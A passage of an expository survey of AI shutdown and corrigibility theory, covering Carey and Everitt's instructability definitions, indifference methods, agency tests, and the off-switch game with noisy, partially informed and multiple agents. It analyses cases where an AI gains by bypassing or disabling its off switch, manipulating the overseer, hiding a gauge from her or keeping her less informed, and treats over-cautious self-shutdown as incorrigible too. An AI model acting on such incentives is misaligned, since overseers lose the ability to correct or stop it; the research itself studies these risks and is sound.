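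Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and keeps the human vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves the human's vigilance. Because the theorem doesn't require caution, an indispensable agent can be non-obstructive. Shutdown alignment implies weak instructability if the agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and remains uncertain enough about what the human wants. Such an agent can reliably stop at the right times only by letting the human give an accurate instruction and following it.

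### Manipulation that the definitions allow

A shutdown instructable agent may still influence the human's mood, preferences, or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to keep its overall effect positive. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. An agent might even manipulate the human into being vigilant. Soares and colleagues' description of corrigibility rules out attempts to manipulate or deceive, which concerns the agent's intentions. Because Carey and Everitt's definition concerns behavior, people can test it without examining the agent's internals, but it applies only to a particular agent paired with a particular human.

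They also argue that a cautious agent that keeps the human vigilant can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This seems too strong for withheld information, since the definition of vigilance depends only on what she observes. Suppose an agent does harm worth −10 in one case out of ten and good worth 10 in the rest, and a gauge shows which case it is. With the gauge, she stops the agent in the bad case and the average is 9. If the agent hides the gauge and she never stops it, the average is 8. She is still vigilant, because 8 is better than the 0 she would get from shutdown. The agent meets all three conditions even though it has removed her means of stopping the harm. The guarantee of non-negative utility still holds, but it protects her influence less than the word "control" suggests.

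### Four algorithms

Carey and Everitt then ask which algorithms produce these properties. Utility indifference, which compensates the agent for reward lost to a shutdown, yields weak instructability under four conditions. The human must remain vigilant when the agent pursues its task as though no shutdown request will come. The agent must still be able to obey, no matter what it did first. Every instruction must have some chance of being given, and shutdown must never be harmful on average.

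Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, scores a policy by adding its expected task reward under do(no request) to its expected shutdown reward under do(request). Because the sum always counts both cases, the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely, but it has to be ready for each. This handles the machinery problem from Soares and colleagues. The obedient software scores 9.99 + 0, which beats the 10 − 1,000 scored by slightly faster software that keeps running after a request. Causal indifference gives full instructability if some obedient policy exists and the optimal policies are cautious and keep the human vigilant.

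The vigilance requirement is demanding. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an agent earns reward by manipulating the human for reasons unrelated to shutdown, and she then sometimes fails to request a shutdown she wants. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate her and then obey, and her average utility is −1/4. Indifference removes the path from the agent's action through her request to the agent's reward, but the action still affects her request as a side effect.

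In an assistance game, an AI maximizes a human's utility while learning what that utility is. The algorithm for these games is shutdown aligned if the AI has learned the human's values exactly and meets three further conditions. Otherwise, it can often fail to be shutdown aligned.

Carey and Everitt propose maximizing any reward function subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. This works by construction if some policy meets all three. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility, and designers who could write that down could have the agent maximize it directly. Carey and Everitt accept this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisors who debate a plan, interpretability tools that detect lying, and penalties for side effects. However, their theorem requires vigilance with probability one, which none of these methods is likely to provide. Obedience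 doesn't depend on the human's values, but designers still have to specify a proper shutdown, including for a system that has delegated work to other agents.

### Who counts as an agent

All these diagrams assume we already know which nodes are decisions. Kenton and colleagues propose a test: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is there 90% of the time. If the experimenters move the cheese to the left and let the mouse learn this, it goes left. A thermostat keeps switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning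 policy that stops adapting when training ends isn't an agent on its own, but the policy together with its training process is. An incentive to disable a switch may therefore belong to the training process, and changing what the switch does after training might not change the policy's behavior.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If she leaves out the true utility, the test labels the variables that feed into it as utilities, and if she leaves out a decision, it labels the decision's effects as decisions. In the machine example, omitting the reward would make shutdown look like one of the machine's final goals.

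Too much detail in a diagram can also mislead. In actor-critic learning, an actor chooses actions using scores from a critic, which is trained to predict the reward. A modeller might draw the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. Since the critic's only objective is accurate prediction, the graphical test then finds no incentive to control the state of the world or the reward. If the state included a working off switch, the test would find no incentive to interfere with it, even though the system might well learn to break it. Drawing the two components as a single agent reveals the incentive. Kenton and colleagues prefer to draw the detailed diagram with two agents, but the single-agent tests don't apply to that version.

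By the same test, an overseer is also an agent, because she would give different instructions if she learned that her stop button now sped the machine up. Carey and Everitt nonetheless draw her request as a chance node, to focus on the AI's decision. This fixes how she responds to what she observes, whatever policy the AI adopts, so she can't grow more suspicious if she learns that machines of this type jam sensors. Everitt and colleagues note that other parties' policies do adapt, and that more information can even hurt an agent if an adversary knows the agent has it.

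In assistance games, the automatic version of the test merges the human overseer and the robot into a single agent that makes all the decisions, because it groups decisions by the utility they serve and the two share the same utility. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version might separate them by what each remembers and observes.

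## The off-switch game, where the overseer's choice carries information

In a causal influence diagram, the overseer's request is a chance node, and the modeller fixes in advance how it depends on what she sees. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) instead lets the overseer make her own decision. A robot is considering an action, and a human who knows what the action is worth to her can allow it or switch the robot off. The robot can bypass the switch, but it may do better by leaving the switch alone, because it would learn something about its own objective from her choice.

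### The game

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U. It can propose the action to her and wait, in which case she either allows it, for a payoff of U, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can switch itself off, which also gives 0.

The robot's objective is to maximize the human's utility, so both players receive the same payoff. The human knows her utility function U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can't tell the robot U, because people can't write their utility functions down correctly.

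In an ordinary MDP, an agent that is uncertain about its rewards and can't learn more about them behaves exactly as if they equaled their averages. If the parcel machine had been equally likely to be earning 0 or 2 per step, and could never find out which, it would still have disabled the button. The off-switch game is different because a press is evidence about U.

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting gives U if she allows the action and 0 if she doesn't, so on average it is worth E[π(U) × U]. The best alternative is either to act, which is worth E[U], or to switch off, which is worth 0. The incentive to defer is therefore

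Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, so acting is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the human presses the switch exactly when the action is bad, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and Δ is +3. If she presses at random 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and Δ is −1.2. She presses 30% of the time in both cases, but her choice depends on U only in the first.

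Like the parcel machine's random shutdowns, a press that doesn't depend on U gives the robot no information, so the robot never gains by waiting for one. Bypassing the human carries no penalty here, so the positive Δ in the first case doesn't come from a penalty for interfering, as it did for the parcel machine.

### Agreeing with the overseer

Comparing waiting with each alternative separately gives the equation another form:

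Δ = the smaller of −E[(1 − π(U)) × U] and E[π(U) × U].

The first quantity is the advantage of waiting over acting. Since 1 − π(U) is the probability of a press, this advantage equals the chance that she presses times the average harm the action would have done in those cases. The second quantity is the advantage of waiting over switching off, which equals the chance that she allows the action times its average payoff when she does. So Δ is zero or more only if the robot would agree with her choice after seeing it. If she pressed, the robot would have to conclude that the action was harmful on average, and if she allowed the action, that it was beneficial on average.

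The robot's deference is narrow. It leaves the switch alone only because it expects a press to convince it that it should shut down.

A human who always makes the better choice is always persuasive. Theorem 1 in *The Off-Switch Game* states that Δ is then the smaller of

E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0),

which are 7 and 3 in the example. Neither can be negative, so the robot never gains by bypassing a rational human. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive. This holds however confident the robot is, but the incentive can become very small. If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.999 and −10 otherwise, Δ is only 0.01, and even a slight cost of asking would outweigh it.

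Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result about the value of information. Free information never makes a decision worse on average, because the decision maker can always ignore it. Waiting for a rational human is equivalent to learning whether U is positive before choosing, which raises the expected payoff from 4 to 7.

Waiting can be worse than acting if the human makes mistakes, because a robot that has chosen to wait can't ignore her answer. Suppose she judges the action correctly only 60% of the time, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 10 = 3, and Δ is −1. If the robot could hear her verdict and then decide for itself, it would act in either case, because even after she objected, the action would have about a 61% chance of being good. The robot would lose nothing by asking, but she would only be advising it.

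A robot that is certain of U learns nothing about U from her choice. If it is sure that U is positive, Δ is −U times the probability that she presses the switch. If it is sure that U is negative, Δ is U times the probability that she allows the action. In both cases, Δ is zero if she never makes a mistake and negative otherwise. For example, if the robot is sure its action is worth 10 and expects her to stop it by mistake 1% of the time, Δ is −0.1.

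The robot's certainty may also be unfounded. If it is sure that an action worth −10 is worth +10, it will think she is mistaken when she presses the off switch. *The Veto Variable* bases its argument about oversight on this kind of agent. It calls a goal settled if the agent expects an override to correct neither the goal nor the agent's errors in pursuing it. Such an agent expects oversight only to hinder it. If an agent is sure of its goal but doubts its own competence, the goal isn't settled in this sense, so the agent could still have a reason to defer.

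### An overseer who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. There is little doubt about what the car should do, and a toddler with an off switch is unlikely to make a better decision than the car.

In the two-outcome example, suppose the human judges correctly with probability q. Waiting is then worth 10q − 3, which is at least 4, the value of acting immediately, if q is 0.7 or more. The robot's best guess, that the action is good, is also right with probability 0.7, so the robot defers to her if she is at least as reliable as that guess.

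People don't make all mistakes equally often, though. They rarely misjudge a disaster but often misjudge something that hardly matters. The noisily rational human captures this with the formula

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

At β = 0 the overseer always makes the better choice, and as β grows toward infinity her chance of doing so approaches 50%. At β = 2 she wrongly blocks an action worth 1 about 38% of the time, but an action worth 10 less than 1% of the time.

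Theorem 2 applies to a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It splits Δ into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action the robot expected to be good or by allowing one it expected to be bad. The second term is the expected loss from these overrides if they were independent of U. In the first term, π′ is the slope of π, the rate at which her probability of allowing an action rises with its value. If the robot's belief about U is normally distributed, the first term equals the covariance between U and her probability of allowing the action. If she tends to block better actions more often, this covariance is negative and the robot never gains by waiting.

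The covariance form of the formula holds for any belief, so it also applies to the two-outcome example. The robot expects to act, and the human overrides it 30% of the time, so the second term is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The covariance is 4.2 if she always judges correctly and 0 if she presses the switch at random, so Δ is +3 in the first case and −1.2 in the second, as before.

The theorem doesn't say directly how unreliable the human has to be before the robot stops deferring, because both terms depend on β. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, which is mainly about several robots, solved this for the noisily rational human. The robot defers exactly when

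|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The proof uses the fact that her probability of pressing can be written as

e^(−U/2β) / (e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)).

The numerator gives more weight to low values of U. Multiplying a normal distribution by it gives another normal distribution, up to a constant, whose mean is lower by σ²/(2β). The denominator is the same for U and −U, so it doesn't affect whether the average is positive or negative. After a press, the robot's average estimate of U therefore has the same sign as μ − σ²/(2β). If μ is positive but smaller than σ²/(2β), a press changes the robot's average estimate from positive to negative, so it judges the action to be bad.

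With μ = 4 and σ = 4, the robot assigns a 16% probability to the action being harmful and defers to the overseer for β up to 2.

| β | Chance that she misjudges an action worth 4 | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.33 | +0.33 |
| 1 | 2% | 4.24 | +0.24 |
| 2 | 12% | 4.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 3.50 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 38% | 2.91 | −1.09 |
| no limit | 50% | 2.00 | −2.00 |

At β = 2 the overseer overrides the robot about 22% of the time, and the two terms in Theorem 2 are both about 0.90. At β = 4 she overrides it 30% of the time. Random overrides at that rate would lower expected utility by 1.21, and the relationship between her overrides and U reduces that loss by only 0.71.

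The threshold depends on the square of σ. If the robot halves its standard deviation from 4 to 2, it stops deferring at β = 0.5 instead of 2. A robot that keeps gathering evidence for an action can therefore stop deferring to a human whose judgment has not worsened.

### When the alternative is switching off

When Δ is negative, the robot's best option may be to switch itself off rather than bypass the human. Suppose μ is −4 instead of 4, with σ = 4 and β = 4. Acting is worth −4, waiting −0.50 and switching off 0, so Δ is again −0.50. The robot does best to switch itself off because it expects the action to be harmful and the human might approve it anyway.

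Agrawal and colleagues prove that this symmetry holds for any belief, as long as the human is equally likely to misjudge an action worth U and one worth −U. Reversing the sign of every payoff leaves Δ unchanged but swaps the roles of acting and switching off. They call an agent corrigible if waiting is at least as good as both alternatives, so a robot that shuts itself down out of caution is as incorrigible as one that disables its switch. If the question is when an agent benefits from removing human influence, only the robot with a positive μ is a problem. The cautious robot also takes the decision away from the human, but it does so by giving up the power to act. If μ is zero, acting and switching off are equally good, and the robot defers however large β is.

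### Lax and cautious overseers

Assuming normal distributions and a noisily rational human simplifies the mathematics, but real beliefs and errors need not fit these assumptions. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop both in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They also object that the original analysis isn't fully game-theoretic, since game theory assumes rational players and the noisily rational human isn't one.

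They solve this by representing her as a rational player whose utility function is random. When there are two options, a human who chooses well with probability p behaves exactly like one who maximizes her true utility with probability p and minimizes it otherwise. Before the game begins, chance decides whether the action is good and whether the robot will face a maximizer or a minimizer. The robot shares the maximizer's interests but plays a zero-sum game against the minimizer, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

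Wängberg and colleagues conclude that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average payoffs of good and bad actions, and the human's probabilities of judging a good action and a bad one correctly. The robot prefers acting to waiting if the value of the good actions the human would wrongly block exceeds the harm of the bad ones she would rightly stop.

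The table shows an odd consequence of treating the two kinds of error separately. It uses the same payoffs as before, +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3.

| Overseer | Good actions allowed | Bad actions stopped | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 7.0 | +3.0 |
| Presses at random | 70% | 30% | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| Cautious | 50% | 100% | 3.5 | −0.5 |
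| Lax | 100% | 10% | 4.3 | +0.3 |

The cautious overseer never lets a bad action through, but the robot gains by bypassing her. It keeps the lax one, who misses nine bad actions out of ten. Because the robot expects its actions to be good, it gives more weight to the good actions an overseer blocks than to the bad ones she stops. Its choice is right if its probabilities are correct. But people often want an overseer because they suspect that the robot's probabilities are wrong, and in that case they would probably prefer the cautious one.

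The five numbers are also less general than Wängberg and colleagues suggest. They are enough only if, among good actions and among bad ones, the human's chance of error doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she wrongly blocks the small one half the time and never blocks the large one. She allows 75% of good actions and their average payoff is 10, so the formula gives an average of 7.5 per good action if the robot waits. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 9.75. A noisily rational human also errs less when more is at stake, so the formula understates the value of deferring to her.

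### Learning what she wants from her choices

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models where that belief comes from. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player acts on it. Here the private information is the human's taste, and the message is a list of choices she has made between pairs of options, which in one example are risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. From these choices the robot works out a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. It then considers replacing the current option with a new one, and can make the change, leave things as they are, or let her decide.

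The human has what economists call bounded rationality, meaning that she chooses as well as her cognitive limits allow. Random noise affects how she sees each option, so she may choose wrongly between two that are nearly as good. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
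| Human boundedly rational | Deferring is never best | Depends on the numbers |

If the human can make mistakes, the robot will defer to her only if it is uncertain about her utility, and even then it may not. A robot that is certain won't defer even if it is wrong about her utility, so the result covers a robot that misreads her pressing the off switch as a mistake. If asking her reduces utility at all, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a rational human.

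Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, each with a randomly generated utility function and 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three other robots, which approximated the full distribution in different ways, all deferred in some simulations and differed little from one another. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that give point predictions, and they name neural networks as an example. Their argument is against keeping only a single estimate, so it would not apply to a neural network that also reports its uncertainty.

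The human and the robot share a payoff, so she has no reason to mislead it about her tastes unless she knows that she is about to choose wrongly. In that case, she could do better in a single game by sending choices that led the robot to share her error. Benavoli and colleagues expect honesty to be best if the game is repeated, but they leave the proof to future work.

They also find it unrealistic that Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone who minimizes her own utility. This doesn't affect the calculation for a single decision, because with two options any mistake means choosing the worse one, whatever the reason. It matters more for a robot that learns from her behavior, because an indifferent person and one who acts against her own interests will show different patterns of choices over time.

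### Choices she can't make

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models options that are hard to compare by giving the human two utility functions, which may conflict. For example, a shop assistant deciding whether to refund a customer might care about both the cost and the company's returns policy.

Suppose option A is better than option B by 4 on the first measure and worse by 2 on the second. The assistant, if she has to choose, may weigh the two measures and pick A whenever the first gets more than a third of the weight. If that weight averages one half but varies from day to day, she will usually pick A and occasionally B. Her choices look inconsistent to the robot, so she appears boundedly rational although she has made no mistake. By the earlier result, a robot that is certain of her utility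 will then never defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues show that the problem goes away if the overseer can say she can't compare the options. They point out that developers who train language models on human preferences generally don't offer this answer, and call the current procedure flawed from the start. That seems too strong a judgment of the whole procedure, but forced choices do make people look less reliable than they are, which lowers the robot's incentive to defer in the off-switch game.

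The same paper also considers a robot that should obey an instruction to shut down even if it disagrees. Persuasion can't achieve this, so the robot needs a separate reason to comply. Benavoli and colleagues add a fixed bonus for doing what the human instructed. The bonus has to exceed anything the robot could gain on its task by disobeying, but that potential gain grows with the number of tasks, so any fixed bonus can become too small. They therefore rank compliance strictly above task performance, and use task performance only to choose between options that comply equally well. Nayebi uses weighted scores to achieve the same aim with finite numbers. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking has a drawback. Driving always carries some risk of killing somebody, so a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all.

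### How uncertain the robot should be

Uncertainty makes a robot more willing to defer, but in calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average payoff is highest when the robot's uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. They consider a designer who programs a robot for customers whose tastes vary, where each customer gives the robot a noisy indication of what she wants. The designer could make the robot treat this indication as less reliable than it is. This would raise Δ, but the robot would make less use of what the customer told it.

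If a robot has normal beliefs with μ = 4 and a justified σ of 2, and the human has β = 2, the threshold implies that the robot should act, for an average payoff of 4. If the designer makes it behave as if σ were 5, it will wait, and the average payoff will fall to about 3.6 because the human will block some good actions.

The loss grows with the number of actions available. A robot with one possible action only has to decide whether to propose it, but a robot with many needs to know something about her preferences to choose a good one. It has to be uncertain enough to accept correction but confident enough to be effective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues infer that it may become harder to give AI systems an incentive to accept oversight as their decisions become more complex.

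In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that a robot no longer needs an off switch if its designers have set up its reasoning correctly and it has truly resolved its uncertainty. This follows from the model, but it depends heavily on the setup being correct. If the robot's description of the world leaves out something the human cares about, the robot can become confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell suggested that designers who think they have identified everything relevant should let the robot weigh up whether to defer, and that others should have it simply obey, at least for a long initial period. He put self-driving cars roughly in the first group, since a passenger who has to turn her attention back to the road will probably drive worse than the car.

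He also used the interview to contrast the game with the shutdown button of Soares and colleagues. Their model contains no human from whom the agent could learn more about its utility, so the best that designers can achieve is indifference. On this reading, an agent in the off-switch game that had learned everything the human could teach it would be in the same position, although Hadfield-Menell pointed out that people's preferences may drift and give it something new to learn.

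The robot might also learn about U without the human. In the model, her decision is the only source of information, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name as an important limitation. Suppose, in the two-outcome example, that she judges correctly 90% of the time, so waiting is worth 6 and Δ is +2. If the robot can instead disable the switch, search her records for evidence that is right 95% of the time, and then decide for itself, that option is worth 0.7 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.05 × 10 = 6.5, and Δ falls to −0.5. The robot now gains by removing her influence, although its initial uncertainty and her accuracy are unchanged.

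## Off-switch games with private information or several agents

In the off-switch game, the human knows the value of the robot's action, and the robot has no information that she lacks. But a machine that writes code or inspects a shelf often has information about its action that the person holding the switch can't see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, gives each side a private observation. The human and the AI still share one payoff, she is still rational, and asking her still carries no penalty, yet the AI's best choice is sometimes to bypass her.

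### The File Deletion Game

A user wants an AI to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI writes code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0, and only the AI knows which it has written. It can run the code at once, discard it, or ask her, in which case she allows or blocks it. Discarded or blocked code is worth 0. Code that runs is worth:

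| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. The user can't see what kind of code it is, so on version 1.0 she expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 and blocks the code. On version 2.0 she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and allows it. The average payoff is 1.

Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks the human only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. She blocks modern code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, which is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The overall average is now 7/4, and no other pair of policies does better.

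The incentive to defer, Δ, therefore depends on what the AI has seen. When it has written modern code, asking is worth 2.5 and both alternatives are worth 0, so Δ is +2.5. When it has written legacy code, the user would block it on the version where it works and allow it on the version where it fails. Asking is then worth −0.5 and running the code is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5.

The user makes no mistake here, given what she knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never gains by bypassing a rational human, but their proof holds only if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows.

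### When one side has nothing to add

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it carries no information about the world beyond what the other player's observation carries. If the AI's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the AI always defers to the human. If the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never defers. The AI's observation is redundant in the original off-switch game, but the result also covers games in which neither player knows the full state of the world.

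Both results can be checked in the File Deletion Game. If the AI can't tell what kind of code it has written, its best policy is to ask every time, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the user can't tell which version she has, she can't improve on the AI's decision. The AI runs legacy code for an average payoff of 1, and modern code averages 0 whether or not it is run, so the overall average is 1/2.

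An AI that becomes able to recognize its own code raises the payoff from 1 to 7/4 by bypassing the user half the time. This is a concern because people worry about shutdown mostly for capable systems, which are likely to know a lot that their overseers don't.

### Telling the human more

Giving the human more information can backfire. In one variant of the game, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. Type A code works on 1.0 and 2.0, and type B code works on 1.1 and 2.0.

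| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the digit is 1, running the code is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.75 on average, so she blocks it. If the digit is 2, she allows it. The AI does best to ask about both types, and the average payoff is 1.

If she sees the full version number, she still blocks the code on version 1.0 but now allows it on version 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average.

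| What she sees | Type A: asking | Type A: running it | Type B: asking | Type B: running it | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Full number | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.33 | 4/3 |

The AI now asks only about type B. Before, when asked about type A, she blocked it on both 1.0 and 1.1, which lost 1 on 1.0 and saved 2 on 1.1. Now she would block it only on 1.0, where it would have worked, so her veto on type A only does harm.

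Garber and colleagues explain such results by examining the combinations of circumstances in which the pair can act. With the extra digit, the pair can run the code in every case except the one worth −5, which was impossible without it. This requires the AI to run type A without asking. If the AI always asked, the user's extra information would still raise the payoff, but only to 7/6.

Making either player's observations less noisy provably never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach. But better information for either player can make the AI ask for approval more often or less often. Suppose an AI can fix the bugs in a user's code but sometimes adds bugs of its own. When the code has few, some or many bugs, the fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. Only the user knows how skilled she is, and if the AI asks, novices agree and experts refuse. An AI that can tell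 all three cases apart goes ahead when there are many bugs and asks otherwise. An AI that can't tell "some" from "many" asks less often, because it goes ahead in both cases and asks only when there are few.

### Asking as a message

When the AI asks about some things and not others, the human can learn something from being asked. In the File Deletion Game, a user who knows the AI's policy can infer from the question that the code is modern. This doesn't change her decision, but in other games such inferences do.

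A human's veto can be worth more when the AI doesn't always ask for her approval. Suppose the human and the AI each see one of two fair coins, and an action is worth 2 if the coins differ and −1 if they match, while not acting is worth 0. If the AI always asks, she learns nothing about its coin. She expects 0.5 from the action whatever her own coin shows, so she always agrees, and the average payoff is 0.5. If the AI instead acts at once when its coin shows heads and asks only when it shows tails, she can infer from being asked that its coin is tails, so she agrees only if hers is heads. The average payoff is then 0.5 when the AI's coin is heads and 1 when it is tails, or 0.75 overall.

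The AI wouldn't need to communicate this way if it could describe what it had seen. Garber and colleagues add a round of messages, which don't themselves affect the payoff, before anyone acts. When the AI can convey everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. When the human can convey everything she has observed, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never defers. In the File Deletion Game, if the AI could tell the user "legacy" or "modern", it could always ask her, she would run the code exactly when it works, and the payoff would rise to 2. The payoff would also rise to 2 if she could tell the AI her version and let it decide alone.

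A communication channel too narrow to carry everything the AI knows can make the AI defer less. In a game adapted from their proof, the AI has written code of type X, Y or Z, the user has one of four machines, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Machine 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| Machine 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Machine 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

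With no messages, the AI does best to ask every time. The user agrees only on machine 4, and the payoff is 60/12 = 5. With a choice of two messages, the AI does best to use them to distinguish X from Y, which matters a great deal, and to run Z without asking. The payoff is then 79/12, or about 6.58. Asking every time, with one message for X and the other for Y or Z, gives 78/12. With a choice of three messages, the AI can name the type, so it again does best to ask every time, and the payoff is about 6.92.

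Removing messages from the human can also make the AI ask her less, but this doesn't always mean it bypasses her. In Garber and colleagues' example, an AI that receives no message from her switches itself off in some cases where a hint would have led it to ask. This over-caution lowers her payoff but doesn't take away her power to stop the AI from acting.

### A human who doesn't read the signal

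To play optimally, the human has to know the AI's policy and draw the right conclusions when it asks her, and finding the best pair of policies may be computationally intractable. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who decides using only what she sees herself. The odd results about information still hold in this case, and a new one is that giving her better information can lower the payoff.

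Suppose there are three equally likely situations and two equally likely types of code. Both types are worth 1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2, type A is worth 2 and type B is worth −3. If the human can recognize only situation 3, she blocks the code there and allows it otherwise. The AI asks her about type A and discards type B, and the expected payoff is 1/2. If she can tell all three situations apart, she also blocks the code in situation 2, where the two types average −0.5. The AI then asks about both types, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3, so the AI would gain by keeping her less informed.

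Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies what is lost when asking carries a penalty and the overseer ignores the information in an AI's question. Suppose a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. For an operator who cares about safety, the grasp is worth −840 with a bad bracket and 430 with a sound one. She can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is bad, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the robot asks and she doesn't treat the question as evidence, she will let it proceed. The robot foresees this and, because asking carries a penalty of 100, grabs the item without asking. The load will probably fall.

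If both understand that the robot asks only about dangerous grasps, she stops it when it asks. The robot gives a probability of one half to her being the kind of operator who minds. Asking loses 100 but avoids an expected loss of 420. It would be worthwhile at any probability above 100/840, or about 12%, however safe she had thought the shelf beforehand. Without the shared understanding, she intervenes only if she already thought a bad bracket more than 34% likely.

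Over repeated rounds, the operator may come to distrust the robot after watching a few stacks fall. The robot can also accept a short-term loss by asking once when it expects her to ignore the question, so that she believes it next time. Tong shows that this works better than never asking if the robot is slightly more confident that she minds. But the robot in this model can only proceed or ask. If it could leave the item on the shelf, it would, unless the other kind of operator gained more than 840 from a grasp that brings the stack down. So some of the harm comes from the robot's inability to leave the item, as well as from poor communication.

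### Why bypassing matters if the payoff is higher

Whenever the AI bypasses the human under optimal play in Garber and colleagues' games, it does so because this is better for her according to the payoff function they share. Garber and colleagues give two reasons to study this behavior anyway. First, understanding shutdown incentives is useful whether or not shutdown is good. Second, the payoff function may not capture everything the human wants. It may be only the closest match to what she acts to maximize, and such functions can't express some complicated preferences.

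In the File Deletion Game, the AI runs code without asking half the time, which raises the average payoff by 0.75 over always asking. But if each unapproved run harms the user by more than 1.5 in ways the payoff leaves out, such as by overriding her wish to decide what runs on her own computer, she would be better off if the AI always asked. An error in the payoffs could matter as much. If legacy code on version 2.0 did damage worth −5 instead of failing harmlessly at −1, running it without asking would lose 1 on average, but an AI that still used the −1 would run it anyway, and she would have no chance to stop it.

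This reply is a convincing reason for caution, but it relies on a possibility that the model excludes. Within the model, designers who force the AI to ask every time reduce the payoff from 7/4 to 1. Nayebi developed his five-score agent in an adapted version of this game, and that agent similarly loses payoff whenever it knows something useful that it can't convey. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how far the designers can trust the payoff function, which they can't determine from the game.

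Garber and colleagues also note that their results assume free feedback, a shared payoff, a single round and, in most cases, a rational human. They don't know how often situations like their counterexamples arise in practice. The results about information and messages show that a well-meant intervention can reduce deference, but not that it usually does.

### Two campaigns and one manager

An overseer may also face several agents at once. Agrawal and colleagues, whose threshold for a single robot was discussed with the off-switch game, ask whether agents that would each defer to the overseer on their own still do so in a group.

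In one example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns. Each of two agents controls one campaign and can launch it directly, ask the marketing manager, or scrap it. If only one campaign runs, everyone's payoff is its profit. If both run, the firm splits its budget, and everyone's payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the profits the campaigns would make alone.

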